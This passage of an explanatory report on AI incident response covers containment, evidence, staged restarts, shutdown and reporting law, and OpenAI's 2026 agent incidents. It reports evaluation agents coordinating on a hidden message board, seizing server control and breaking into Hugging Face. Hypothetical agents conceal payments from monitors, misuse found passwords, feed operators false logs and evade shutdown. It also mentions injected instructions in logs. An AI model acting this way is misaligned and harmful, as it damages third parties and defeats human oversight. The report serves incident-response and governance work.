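The first grade is provisional. If the engineer later finds that the agent has also been giving out addresses, the incident becomes severe. The commander may then need more staff, more senior managers or both.

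In CoSAI's example of how to divide the work, the commander is accountable for declaring an incident and taking a model offline, and an AI engineer carries out both. The communications team writes public statements, but the legal team is accountable for them. The legal team is also consulted about taking a model offline. If the retailer followed this, it would lose $45 a minute while someone tried to reach a lawyer. CoSAI tells organisations to adapt the example, so the retailer could reasonably inform its lawyers after the halt instead. They still need to know early, because some laws set short deadlines for reporting incidents.

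### Stopping the harm without losing the evidence

CoSAI recommends copying the evidence before containing an incident. Containing an AI incident may include clearing an agent's memory or deleting its conversation history, which could destroy the only record of what went wrong. But if copying took half an hour, the refund agent would lose another $1,350. Revoking its payment key doesn't destroy any evidence, so operations can do that first, then copy the records before resetting anything.

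The retailer can copy only what it has recorded. The table applies CoSAI's main recommendations to the refund agent.

| Record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | Whether the developer changed the model that night |
| System prompt and its version | That the return deadline is missing |
| Customers' messages and the agent's exact replies | Whether a customer tricked the agent, and what it promised |
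| Retrieved documents | Whether it read an old refund policy |
| Tool calls and their results | Whether it looked up the return date, and what it found |
| Settings | Whether someone changed its limits or the randomness of its replies |
| Time, user and session number | Which records belong to the same request |

These records take up space and contain personal information, so the retailer can't keep them all forever. CoSAI advises deciding during system design how long to keep data. The longest silent failure that Wu documented lasted 60 days, so if the retailer deleted its logs after 30 days, it would lose the evidence of how such a fault began.

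Investigators can use a language model to search the logs, but CoSAI warns that attackers may target such tools too. For example, a customer's message in the logs might contain hidden instructions for the model to ignore certain payments. The model should therefore run in isolation, with no access to live systems, and a person should check its main findings against the original records.

### Why a fault may not reproduce

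Engineers usually try to reproduce a fault before repairing it, but an AI model's answers can vary from run to run, which is why CoSAI stresses keeping the original output. By the next morning, someone may also have corrected the refund policy, a parcel may have arrived, or the developer may have updated the model. Engineers can remove some of these differences by giving the agent the saved results of its tool calls instead of letting it make the calls again.

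Random variation also makes it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Suppose the agent gets a particular request wrong one time in five. Engineers would have to rerun the request 14 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake. If they changed the prompt and then saw five correct answers in a row, this would be weak evidence that the change had worked, because the same result would occur about a third of the time even if the change had done nothing.

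### Finding and correcting the wrong payments

An accurate diagnosis saves far more staff time than it requires. Checking all 6,300 of the faulty agent's requests by hand would take 525 hours, but once engineers know that the prompt lacks a return deadline, they can find the 567 extra wrong payments within minutes by searching the payment records for late returns.

Nelson and colleagues say that working out the size of an incident is often one of the hardest parts of the response, and warn that a superficial search can leave the incident running elsewhere. The retailer should check whether any other agent uses the same prompt. It should also check a random sample of 100 of the remaining payments. About one would normally be wrong, so if ten are, the agent probably has a second fault.

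The retailer then has to decide whether to ask customers to return the money. At ten minutes per customer, this would take about 95 hours and annoy people who had done nothing wrong, so the retailer may prefer to accept the loss. It would have less choice if the agent had instead refused valid refunds, because it would owe money to every affected customer, including those who never complained.

A company may also have to pay when its agent misinforms a customer. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. The airline refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The retailer should therefore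 search the conversations for all customers the agent told there was no deadline, including those who haven't yet sent anything back.

### Choosing a repair

A quick repair may be less reliable than a slow one. The times below are rough estimates.

| Repair | Usual time | How certain it is |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt | Minutes to write, hours to test | The model may not always follow it, and other behaviour may change |
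| Add a filter | Hours to days | Reliable for cases that a fixed rule can describe, but no help with others |
| Roll back | Minutes to a day | Good if the old version worked and nothing else has changed |
| Retrain the model | Weeks or more | Unknown until engineers have tested the new model thoroughly |

OpenAI used two of these repairs after its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. It first changed the system prompt to limit the harm, then began the slower rollback. A quick prompt change can also cause new problems, as when an instruction to be brief made Claude Code's work worse.

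The refund agent's old prompt had worked well, so rolling back to it is the obvious choice. The retailer can also add a filter to the payment program that stops any refund for a late return unless an employee approves it. The filter is ordinary code that compares two dates, so it works whatever the model writes. Retraining would be pointless because nothing was wrong with the model.

### What the developer and the deployer each do

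In this incident, the retailer caused the fault, but its engineers may not know that at first. They can check by running the saved requests through the current model with the old prompt. If the mistakes disappear, the new prompt is probably responsible. If they continue, the engineers should look at the model and the data it receives.

CoSAI (2026) warns that incidents take longer to resolve when it is unclear which company is responsible for what. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) suggests that deployers disable affected applications and coordinate with the developer, while developers may have to block access, retrain the model or return to an earlier one. The table divides the rest of the response between deployers and developers in the same way.

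| Stage | Retailer | Model developer |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Watches refunds and complaints | Looks for similar faults among all its customers |
| Contain | Disables the payment tool | Blocks access or isolates the affected servers |
| Preserve evidence | Saves prompts, documents, tool calls and settings | Keeps the exact model version and its server records |
| Repair | Corrects its prompt, filters and permissions | Corrects, replaces or retrains the model |
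| Put things right | Contacts its customers | Tells deployers which of their requests the fault affected |

The evidence is much more useful if the two companies can match their records, for example through a shared request number. The retailer should also ask the developer early to keep the model version, since the retailer can't make its own copy. Nelson and colleagues advise putting the division of work in the contract, including what the supplier may do without asking. CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* makes the model provider responsible for a process for disclosing weaknesses in the model itself.

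### Restarting in stages

An agent that answers requests again has not necessarily recovered, because the faulty one answered them too. The retailer might require all of the following before it restarts payments:

- Engineers can explain the cause, and the explanation fits the saved records.
- The agent refuses the 567 late returns when engineers replay them with payments switched off.
- It handles a sample of ordinary requests as well as before.
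- Staff have settled every queued and half-finished payment.
- The monitor raises an alert when engineers reintroduce the fault on a test copy.
- Someone other than the engineer who made the repair approves the restart.

Sometimes engineers never find the cause. The retailer could then restart the agent with less authority, for example by letting it recommend refunds but requiring an employee to approve them.

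CoSAI recommends restoring service gradually, with closer monitoring than usual. The retailer might begin with 20% of requests, then move to 50% and then 100%. At each stage, staff check 100 random decisions, and the agent passes if no more than three are wrong. A healthy agent with a 1% error rate passes this test 98% of the time, while one with the original 10% fault passes less than 1% of the time. Requiring a perfect score would be too strict, because the healthy agent would fail 63% of the time.

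A partial repair is harder to detect. If a repair only reduced the error rate to 5%, the agent would pass any one check about a quarter of the time, but all three less than 2% of the time. Each check takes four employees about two hours, so an agent that starts at 15:00 and passes the first two could reach full traffic at about 19:00. During the checks, those employees can't process refunds, and the backlog grows by another 48 requests an hour. A company under pressure to clear its backlog may be tempted to skip the later checks, so it should agree on them beforehand.

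### Blameless postmortems and accountability

CoSAI recommends holding a review, known as a blameless postmortem, within one or two weeks, in which all the teams involved look for ways to improve the system without blaming individuals. The retailer would learn more by asking why deleting one line could cost $28,350 than by concluding only that the engineer who deleted it should take more care. It could then fix four problems: nobody had to approve prompt changes, no test covered late returns, the payment program didn't check dates, and the on-call engineer lacked the authority to stop payments.

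Engineers should make some repairs without waiting for the meeting. Nelson and colleagues advise sharing lessons as soon as they emerge. If engineers discover at noon that no test covers late returns, they can add one that afternoon.

Blameless reviews can, however, weaken accountability. If reviews attribute every failure to systems rather than people, a manager who repeatedly refused to pay for monitoring may escape criticism, and customers may feel nobody has answered for their losses. People may also take fewer precautions if they know they won't be held responsible for carelessness.

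People are more likely to admit mistakes if they won't lose their jobs for doing so. An engineer who expects punishment may hide the prompt change, and the retailer could then spend days looking for the cause. The company remains responsible to its customers, and each repair has a named owner who is accountable for it. Deliberate harm needs a separate process, and Nelson and colleagues would involve human resources if they suspected an employee of causing an incident on purpose.

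This reply is convincing for an honest slip by an engineer, but less so for managers' decisions. A postmortem that avoids blame by omitting a manager's refusal to fund monitoring also omits one of the causes. The postmortem should state who decided what and what they knew at the time, without recommending punishment. Someone senior should check that the repairs happen. If the same fault returns because nobody finished them, the owner should have to explain why.

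### What organisations are reported to do

Most postmortems stay private, so researchers who want to compare responses often rely on the news. Popchanovska and colleagues took 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, and used one news article for each. The language model GPT-5-mini extracted the reported responses and gave each entry up to five labels. It found responses in 6,902 entries and labelled all but nine of them.

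The researchers began with an MIT classification with four categories of planned safety measures: governance, technical security, operations and transparency. They added four categories for responses that it did not treat separately, such as court action and denial, making eight categories and 32 subcategories in total. The table gives some of the main ones, with the range across the three databases. An entry can appear in several rows.

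| Reported response | Share of labelled entries |
|---|---|
| Legal, regulatory or police action | 34–45% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30–43% |
| Incident reporting | 29–42% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of the system | 20–25% |
| Financial or market measures, such as compensation | 13–16% |
| Avoidance or denial | 3–4% |

To check the labels, two people independently coded 300 entries. The researchers measured agreement as the number of labels two coders shared, divided by the number either had used. The two people scored 0.66 with each other and chose identical sets of labels for only 27% of entries. The model agreed more closely with each of them, scoring 0.76 and 0.81. However, the people and the model had received only the names of the subcategories, without definitions, so they may have shared misunderstandings. Another language model compared a sample of the extracted responses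 with the original articles and judged 87% of them faithful.

The low share of restrictions resembles Perez's finding that about 80% of reported cases involved no stop. Both results rely on public reports, so they are not independent evidence of how often companies halt their systems. Newspapers are much more likely to cover a lawsuit than an engineer quietly disabling a tool, and they rarely cover near misses. The data may also miss repairs made months later, because each entry uses only one article.

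The data also cannot show how often organisations did nothing. The model found no response in 5% of entries from the AI Incident Database but in 35% of those from the OECD's monitor. This difference may reflect the articles more than the organisations' behaviour, since the model also recorded no response when an article did not describe an AI incident. Journalists can easily miss silence and delay, so avoidance is probably more common than the table shows.

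Organisations also may not do what they announce. The technology news site CNET had to correct more than half of its AI-written stories. In January 2023 it told staff that it would stop using AI to write articles, but by February it was reportedly preparing to start again. Popchanovska and colleagues recorded what organisations reportedly did or promised, and did not test whether any response reduced harm.

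### Where experts rank response playbooks

A playbook sets out what to do in a particular kind of incident, so that staff don't have to invent a plan during one. Gekker and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company Irregular or the research organisation RAND, rank developing AI incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness among projects to improve AI security, though they don't place it among the ten most important.

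They began with five interviews and a list of 60 possible projects, which grew to 68. At a workshop, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society rated the projects' importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort required, and researchers counted the existing work on each project. The formula was:

**cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))**

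Playbooks had the fourth-highest score but are third on this list because the researchers left out a higher-scoring project, on security audits, that also appeared among the most important. Specifications for security testing by simulated attackers, a service that Irregular sells, ranked one place above playbooks.

The ranking is also sensitive to individual experts' ratings. Before averaging the importance ratings, the researchers converted the marks from 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a top mark counted ten times as much as the next one. Playbooks averaged 11.5, which is possible only if at least one expert gave them the top mark. If that expert had given a 4 instead, the average would have been about 5 or lower. The cost-effectiveness score would have dropped from 1.00 to about 0.44, and playbooks would have fallen out of the top ten.

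## What the law says about shutdown and incident reporting

Companies adopt most of the practices described so far voluntarily, but a few laws now require some of them. Some laws require an organisation to be able to stop an AI system, and others require it to report serious failures to the authorities. In early December 2026, the EU's rules on stopping AI systems had passed but did not yet apply to most of the systems they cover, and the main American proposals had not become law. Incident reporting rules are further along, with California's in force and New York's taking effect in January 2027.

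### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which it defines mainly by their use. These include AI used to screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help keep the electricity supply safe. Handling refunds is not on the list, so the retailer would not have these duties.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the company that develops a high-risk system to build it so that people can oversee it while it runs. Those people must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The article sets no time limit for the halt.

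Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An on-call engineer who has the password but no right to use it would probably not meet this requirement. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the national regulator. For example, a bank that suspects its loan model of rejecting applicants because of their ethnicity could not wait for proof before suspending it.

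In May, EU legislators agreed to postpone these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The bank would still have duties under discrimination and banking law in the meantime.

A company that builds on another company's model may find the duties hard to meet. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 into a checklist for recruitment software. They say that whoever builds the finished recruitment system is responsible for its compliance, even if another company developed the model inside it. If the model's developer withholds technical details, the builder may be unable to show that the system complies, and the employer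 using it may struggle to oversee it. The researchers illustrated the checklist with a simplified example but have not measured whether it improves oversight.

European officials can also intervene themselves. A national regulator can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system within 15 working days or sooner. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it, and to fine the developer for refusing. These powers come from product safety law, where a response within days or weeks is often fast enough, but an AI agent attacking other companies' computers could do a lot of damage in that time.

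### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US has no equivalent national law. The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would cover systems based on their cost rather than their use, with a threshold of $100 million for the computing power used in development, valued at US cloud prices. It would apply to companies that run a system above that threshold, offer it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Act would not cover the retailer, but it might cover the developer of the retailer's model.

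A covered company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use;
- shut the system down.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would write the detailed rules within 90 days. It would also have to consider gentler measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to an earlier version.

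DHS could order a halt if it determined, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something unintended that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage;
- the system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
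- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The sponsors' announcement, Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill itself is narrower in one respect, because DHS could halt a model only after an incident, not merely because the model seemed dangerous. It is also much broader, because only one of the four kinds of incident requires a minimum amount of harm. A coding agent that hid a trivial shortcut from its monitor would count as an incident, although the bill requires DHS's response to be proportionate.

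The company would have to obey an order as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its records, tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had acted. DHS would then verify compliance itself. The company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, but the model would stay off in the meantime. If DHS did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. The bill does not specify when an order expires or what the company must show before restarting.

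Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. That is about two weeks' revenue for a company earning $500 million a year from its model. A company earning $40 billion a year takes in about $110 million a day, so it could lose less by paying than by switching its model off. But DHS could ask the Attorney General to take such a company to court.

The bill may not cover the incident that drew attention to it. Two days before the bill's introduction, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, but the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and is aimed at systems offered to others. DHS might argue that an agent attacking another company is no longer in a test. The bill supports that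 reading by defining red-teaming, one kind of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. Congress could settle the question by stating that the exclusion ends when a system leaves its test environment.

In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

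### Other American proposals

Feldgoise and colleagues group Lieu's bill with three other recent proposals: Senate bill S. 5417, a House bill from Representative Tom Kean, and an executive order from California Governor Gavin Newsom. All four concern rapid shutdown, and some proposals of this kind would also let officials order a shutdown.

In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to advance an AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (Bolt, 2026), an opinion piece that sides with Paul, reports that he mentioned the bill's risks and the need to understand AI regulation better. His objection does not show how many senators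 would have voted for the bill.

Newsom's order of 18 September 2026 told two state agencies to recommend changes to state law by 16 November, but did not itself require AI companies to build a kill switch (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The agencies had to consider how to require a kill switch, outside evaluation of models and independent checks of companies' safety plans. Newsom then named four outside advisers, including the AI alignment researcher Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office (*Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight*, 2026). The Lost Coast Outpost (2026), in *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, reports that the recommendations he released on 18 November would let state officials order an immediate emergency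 shutdown of AI systems they consider dangerous. The legislature would have to pass a law before officials had this power.

Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which contained a similar requirement. Before training a model costing more than $100 million, developers would have had to be able to shut it down. Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. Lieu's bill is open to the same criticism. But SB 1047 would have left less doubt about unreleased models, because it would have covered models in training.

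New York Governor Kathy Hochul said in September that the state could next consider kill switches, according to *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act* (Clark, 2026).

| Rule | What it covers | Can officials order a halt? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk uses | Yes, under other articles | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Very costly systems with large revenues | Yes, after a covered incident | In committee |
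| California's 2026 recommendations | Frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones | Yes | Not yet law |
| California's SB 1047 | Very costly models, including in training | Only through a court | Vetoed in 2024 |

### Whether governments should be able to order a halt

A government can weigh the harm to everyone, including harm that a company counting only its own losses would ignore. It may also have intelligence the company lacks, for example that a foreign group is using the model in an attack. Unless the law requires a shutdown switch, a company may not have a working one when officials ask it to stop. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, calls this a gap in current law in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

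A statute could also restrain officials, who can already halt a model by other means. An order under export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June, after Amazon researchers found a way around the model's safeguards. Lieu's bill would not have authorised that order, because discovering such a weakness is not a covered incident. For orders it does authorise, the bill would require notice to users and a report to Congress. However, it leaves export controls in place, so officials could still use them to avoid its limits.

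The main argument against such a power is that using it would harm people who did nothing wrong. Suppose 10,000 companies like the retailer rely on the same model, and a halt costs each of them $400 an hour, or $4 million an hour together. If the suspected incident would do $10 million of harm an hour, officials should be at least 40% sure of it before halting the model for everyone. Suspending only the 50 accounts involved would cost $20,000 an hour. If that stopped the harm, it would be worthwhile even if the probability of an incident were only 0.2%. The estimate leaves out hospitals and emergency services, where a sudden halt could kill people.

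Officials could also misuse the power, for example to punish a company that had criticised them or to help its competitor. A vague trigger would make this easier, and "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer" is vague. Court review offers some protection, but a company whose model stays off during the case may lose its customers even if it wins.

Officials may also have to decide with poor information. Feldgoise and colleagues list what they would need to know, including where the incident comes from, who controls the relevant switch, how to reach that person and how to verify that the halt worked. When Hugging Face first announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it, the public did not yet know that the agent ran on OpenAI's models. An official who wanted to order a halt that day might not have known which company to call. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone,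 Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would order a halt, what the order would shut off and when it would be justified.

These objections apply more strongly to a general power to switch off dangerous models than to a narrow one. A law could let officials suspend the accounts or abilities involved for, say, 72 hours, require a judge's approval for anything longer or broader, and require officials to publish their reasons afterwards. Lieu's bill includes narrow measures and a report to Congress, but no time limit.

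### Brown University's study of cutting the power

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University study published in October 2026, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues examined whether US authorities could cut off electricity to stop an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and legally.

The study treats a power cut as the last of six steps, because it is the least precise and the most costly.

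| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or deployer | The AI hides what it is doing |
| Disconnect it or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on other companies' computers |
| Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or cannot be reached |
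| Force a network disconnection | Internet and data centre companies | One connection is missed, or the legal power is unclear |
| Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the computers running |

Colgan and colleagues describe a case in which all the earlier steps might fail. A developer licenses a model to a medium-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins extorting money disguised as consulting fees. It creates new credentials for itself and feeds the firm false logs. The developer cannot shut the agent down because it does not control the firm's copy of the model.

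Officials would first have to find the right building. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so it could be done in many more places, including smaller and less conspicuous ones. Even if the utility cut the power, backup generators or batteries might keep the computers running, as happened at data centres in two recent grid disconnections. The study also found several legal and institutional uncertainties. If the companies did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts, which takes time.

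The failures are also not independent, because an AI system trying to avoid shutdown might deceive the people who would order the shutdown or interfere with the computers that would carry it out. Six possible steps therefore don't provide six separate chances of success.

The case is invented, and the study does not estimate how likely it is. Colgan and colleagues chose a moderately dangerous system at an identifiable site because they expect officials to disregard many legal obstacles in an extreme emergency. They acknowledge that shutdown probably won't work against an agent that can move to other computers faster than officials can find it. Their study covers only US domestic authority, so it does not address whether other countries could act faster.

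The study criticises current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. Lieu's bill, for example, would require large developers to be able to stop their own systems, but the medium-sized firm in the study's example and the data centre would probably both earn too little to be covered. The developer might be covered, but it could comply only if it kept some remote control over every copy it licensed. DHS could require this in its rules, but remote control would give attackers another target and customers another reason to worry about sudden shutdowns.

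### Four reporting rules compared

Officials can learn from mandatory incident reports that a system may need to be halted, or about faults that could affect other users, but a reporting duty does not itself stop a system. The four main rules differ in what they cover and how quickly they require a report.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National regulator | Nothing automatically |
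| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | One of the most powerful models is involved in similar harm or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a breach; 10 for a death; 15 otherwise | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators | Nothing automatically |
| California's SB 53 | Loss of control or tampering with a frontier model causes death or injury; a catastrophic risk materialises; or a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Anonymous yearly summary from 2027 |
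| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | 72 hours | New office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Yearly report by the office |

Article 73 will have little practical effect until the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the developer, which normally makes the report. The developer can send an incomplete report and add to it later. Before informing the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could make the cause harder to find. It could probably revoke a key, but it could not overwrite the only copy of the model by retraining it.

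Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones, to report serious incidents without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for its signatories. They also agree to provide an update at least every four weeks while an incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of its end.

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Many failures that companies would consider serious fall well below this threshold. In his September order, Newsom therefore also asked for ways to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", such as the summer's break-ins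 by AI agents.

New York amended the RAISE Act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, but kept its 72-hour reporting deadline, which is shorter than California's. An early report helps officials only if they can act on partial information. In Anthropic's 2025 incident, the company took weeks to work out that three faults had overlapped, so a report after 72 hours could have described the symptoms but not the cause.

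All these deadlines begin only once a company knows, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has happened. If the refund agent had a reportable fault that went undetected for 60 days, a developer with a 15-day deadline could lawfully report it on day 75. A strict deadline therefore doesn't replace monitoring, and might discourage a company from looking closely for faults.

The public will learn little from any of these rules. California exempts individual reports from its public records law, and Lieu's bill, which would require reports to DHS within 15 days, would similarly protect companies' nonpublic information. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank, and full details of a weakness could help attackers. But a retailer choosing between two models could not look up which had caused more incidents, and would have to rely on the news and voluntary disclosures such as those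 OpenAI has promised.

A federal law could also override the state rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would have barred states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas including incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reported that on 19 November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would keep state laws where they protect people better. She had not published the new text by the end of the month.

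### One incident under five rules

Suppose the refund agent runs on a frontier model from a large American developer that has signed the EU code. One night, trying to clear its queue, the agent hides some of its payments from the retailer's monitor. It also uses a password it found in an e-mail to enter a delivery company's computers and mark missing parcels as returned. The retailer loses $28,350, and nobody is hurt. On Monday 1 March 2027, the retailer reports this to the developer, and the developer confirms it the same day.

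| Rule | Must the developer report it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | No | Handling refunds is not a high-risk use |
| EU code of practice | Possibly, by 6 March | The break-in may count as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not | Nobody was hurt, and the agent deceived the retailer, not the developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably not | Its definition is similar to California's |
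| AI Kill Switch Act, if in force | Yes, by 16 March | The agent concealed its actions from a monitor |

Under the last of these, DHS could also order the developer to act. Shutting down a model that thousands of companies use would hardly be a proportionate response to a loss of $28,350, but suspending the retailer's account might be.

Suppose one of the false entries also cancelled the delivery of a replacement inhaler, and the customer died. If the authorities accepted that a loss of control had caused the death, the developer would have to report to New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March. The EU code would require a report on the death by 11 March, if the break-in had not already required one. Article 73 would still not apply, because the agent's use would not have changed.

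None of these rules requires the retailer to report to a government. It is more likely to have duties under laws that aren't specific to AI. If the agent had instead sent European customers' addresses to strangers, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would normally require the retailer to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of discovering the breach. If the risk to those customers was high, the retailer would also have to tell them without undue delay.

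## OpenAI's 2026 agent incidents: signals, decisions and response

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in internal training and evaluation, not in a customer product. The evaluation, called ExploitGym, measures how well models can attack software. OpenAI had therefore run the agents without some of the safeguards its products have and relied on isolating them from the internet. Its staff saw several warning signs in the weeks before the break-in and could have stopped the tests each time.

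Most of the evidence about these decisions comes from OpenAI. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, organisations that study risks from AI, spent six days at the company for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They focused on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Their remit excluded OpenAI's investigation and the earlier incidents in training, so they could not confirm who knew what in May and June.

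### The signals and the decisions

The table is based on OpenAI's technical report. The "message board" was a shared internal server where agents left messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

| Date | Who knew what | What they could have halted | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The training runs, or access to the server | Let the runs continue; incident leaders did not learn of the board |
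| 27 June | On-call staff traced a security alert to ExploitGym and found the board | The evaluation | Advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Responders found that agents had overloaded the server and gained administrator control of it | All cybersecurity evaluations | Rebuilt the server; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an unidentified AI agent | OpenAI's evaluations, still running | OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
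| 19 July | OpenAI's security staff received an alert about unusual activity on the server | The evaluation | Began stopping it five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Both companies realised that they were investigating the same agents | The evaluation and the models | Blocked the evaluation and restricted internet access |

The staff on call on 27 June had much better information than the incident leaders. They may have expected a hacking test to set off security alarms, which would help explain their decision. But the test did not require agents on separate tasks to exchange messages.

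The response to the outage came closest to preventing the break-in. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the weakness it had found. The rebuild also erased the message board, whose significance the incident leaders had not understood. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC. The engineers had repaired one weakness without learning how so many separate agents had come to share it, so they could not yet explain the cause. Explaining the cause was the first condition suggested earlier for restarting the refund agent.

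Hugging Face's own security team stopped the intrusion on 13 July by cutting off the agents' network access, four and a half days after the agents first acted, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. By then the agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and copied four private code repositories.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that when staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attacker's commands, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they looked like an attack. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own computers, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face advises companies to choose and check such a model before they need it.

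OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. The companies connected OpenAI to the intrusion three days later. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that OpenAI had found during its internal investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the intruder had used them. The name of OpenAI's server also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation, so the companies might have made the connection sooner if they had compared technical records on 17 July.

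At least one copy of the main model involved, an unreleased research model, kept running after the evaluation was halted. OpenAI believed it had shut down all work using that family of models by 23 July. But it stopped the main model's remaining training and use only on 25 July, and it found and shut down another version from the same family on 29 July.

### How long it took to stop

The intervals below treat 26 May as the date of the first staff observation, since OpenAI gives only an approximate one.

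| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| First message on the board (12 May) to first staff observation | 14 days |
| First staff observation to the halt of 19 July | 54 days |
| Alert of 27 June to the halt of 19 July | 22 days |
| Alert of 19 July to the start of the halt | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Start of the halt to the shutdown of the last known version | 10 days |

In the refund example, detection took about three-quarters of the time before the agent stopped, and the decision took less than a fifth. Here the proportions were almost reversed. About 80% of the time from the first message to the halt (54 days, including a short interruption in early July) came after the first observation, so better detection alone would have saved comparatively little time.

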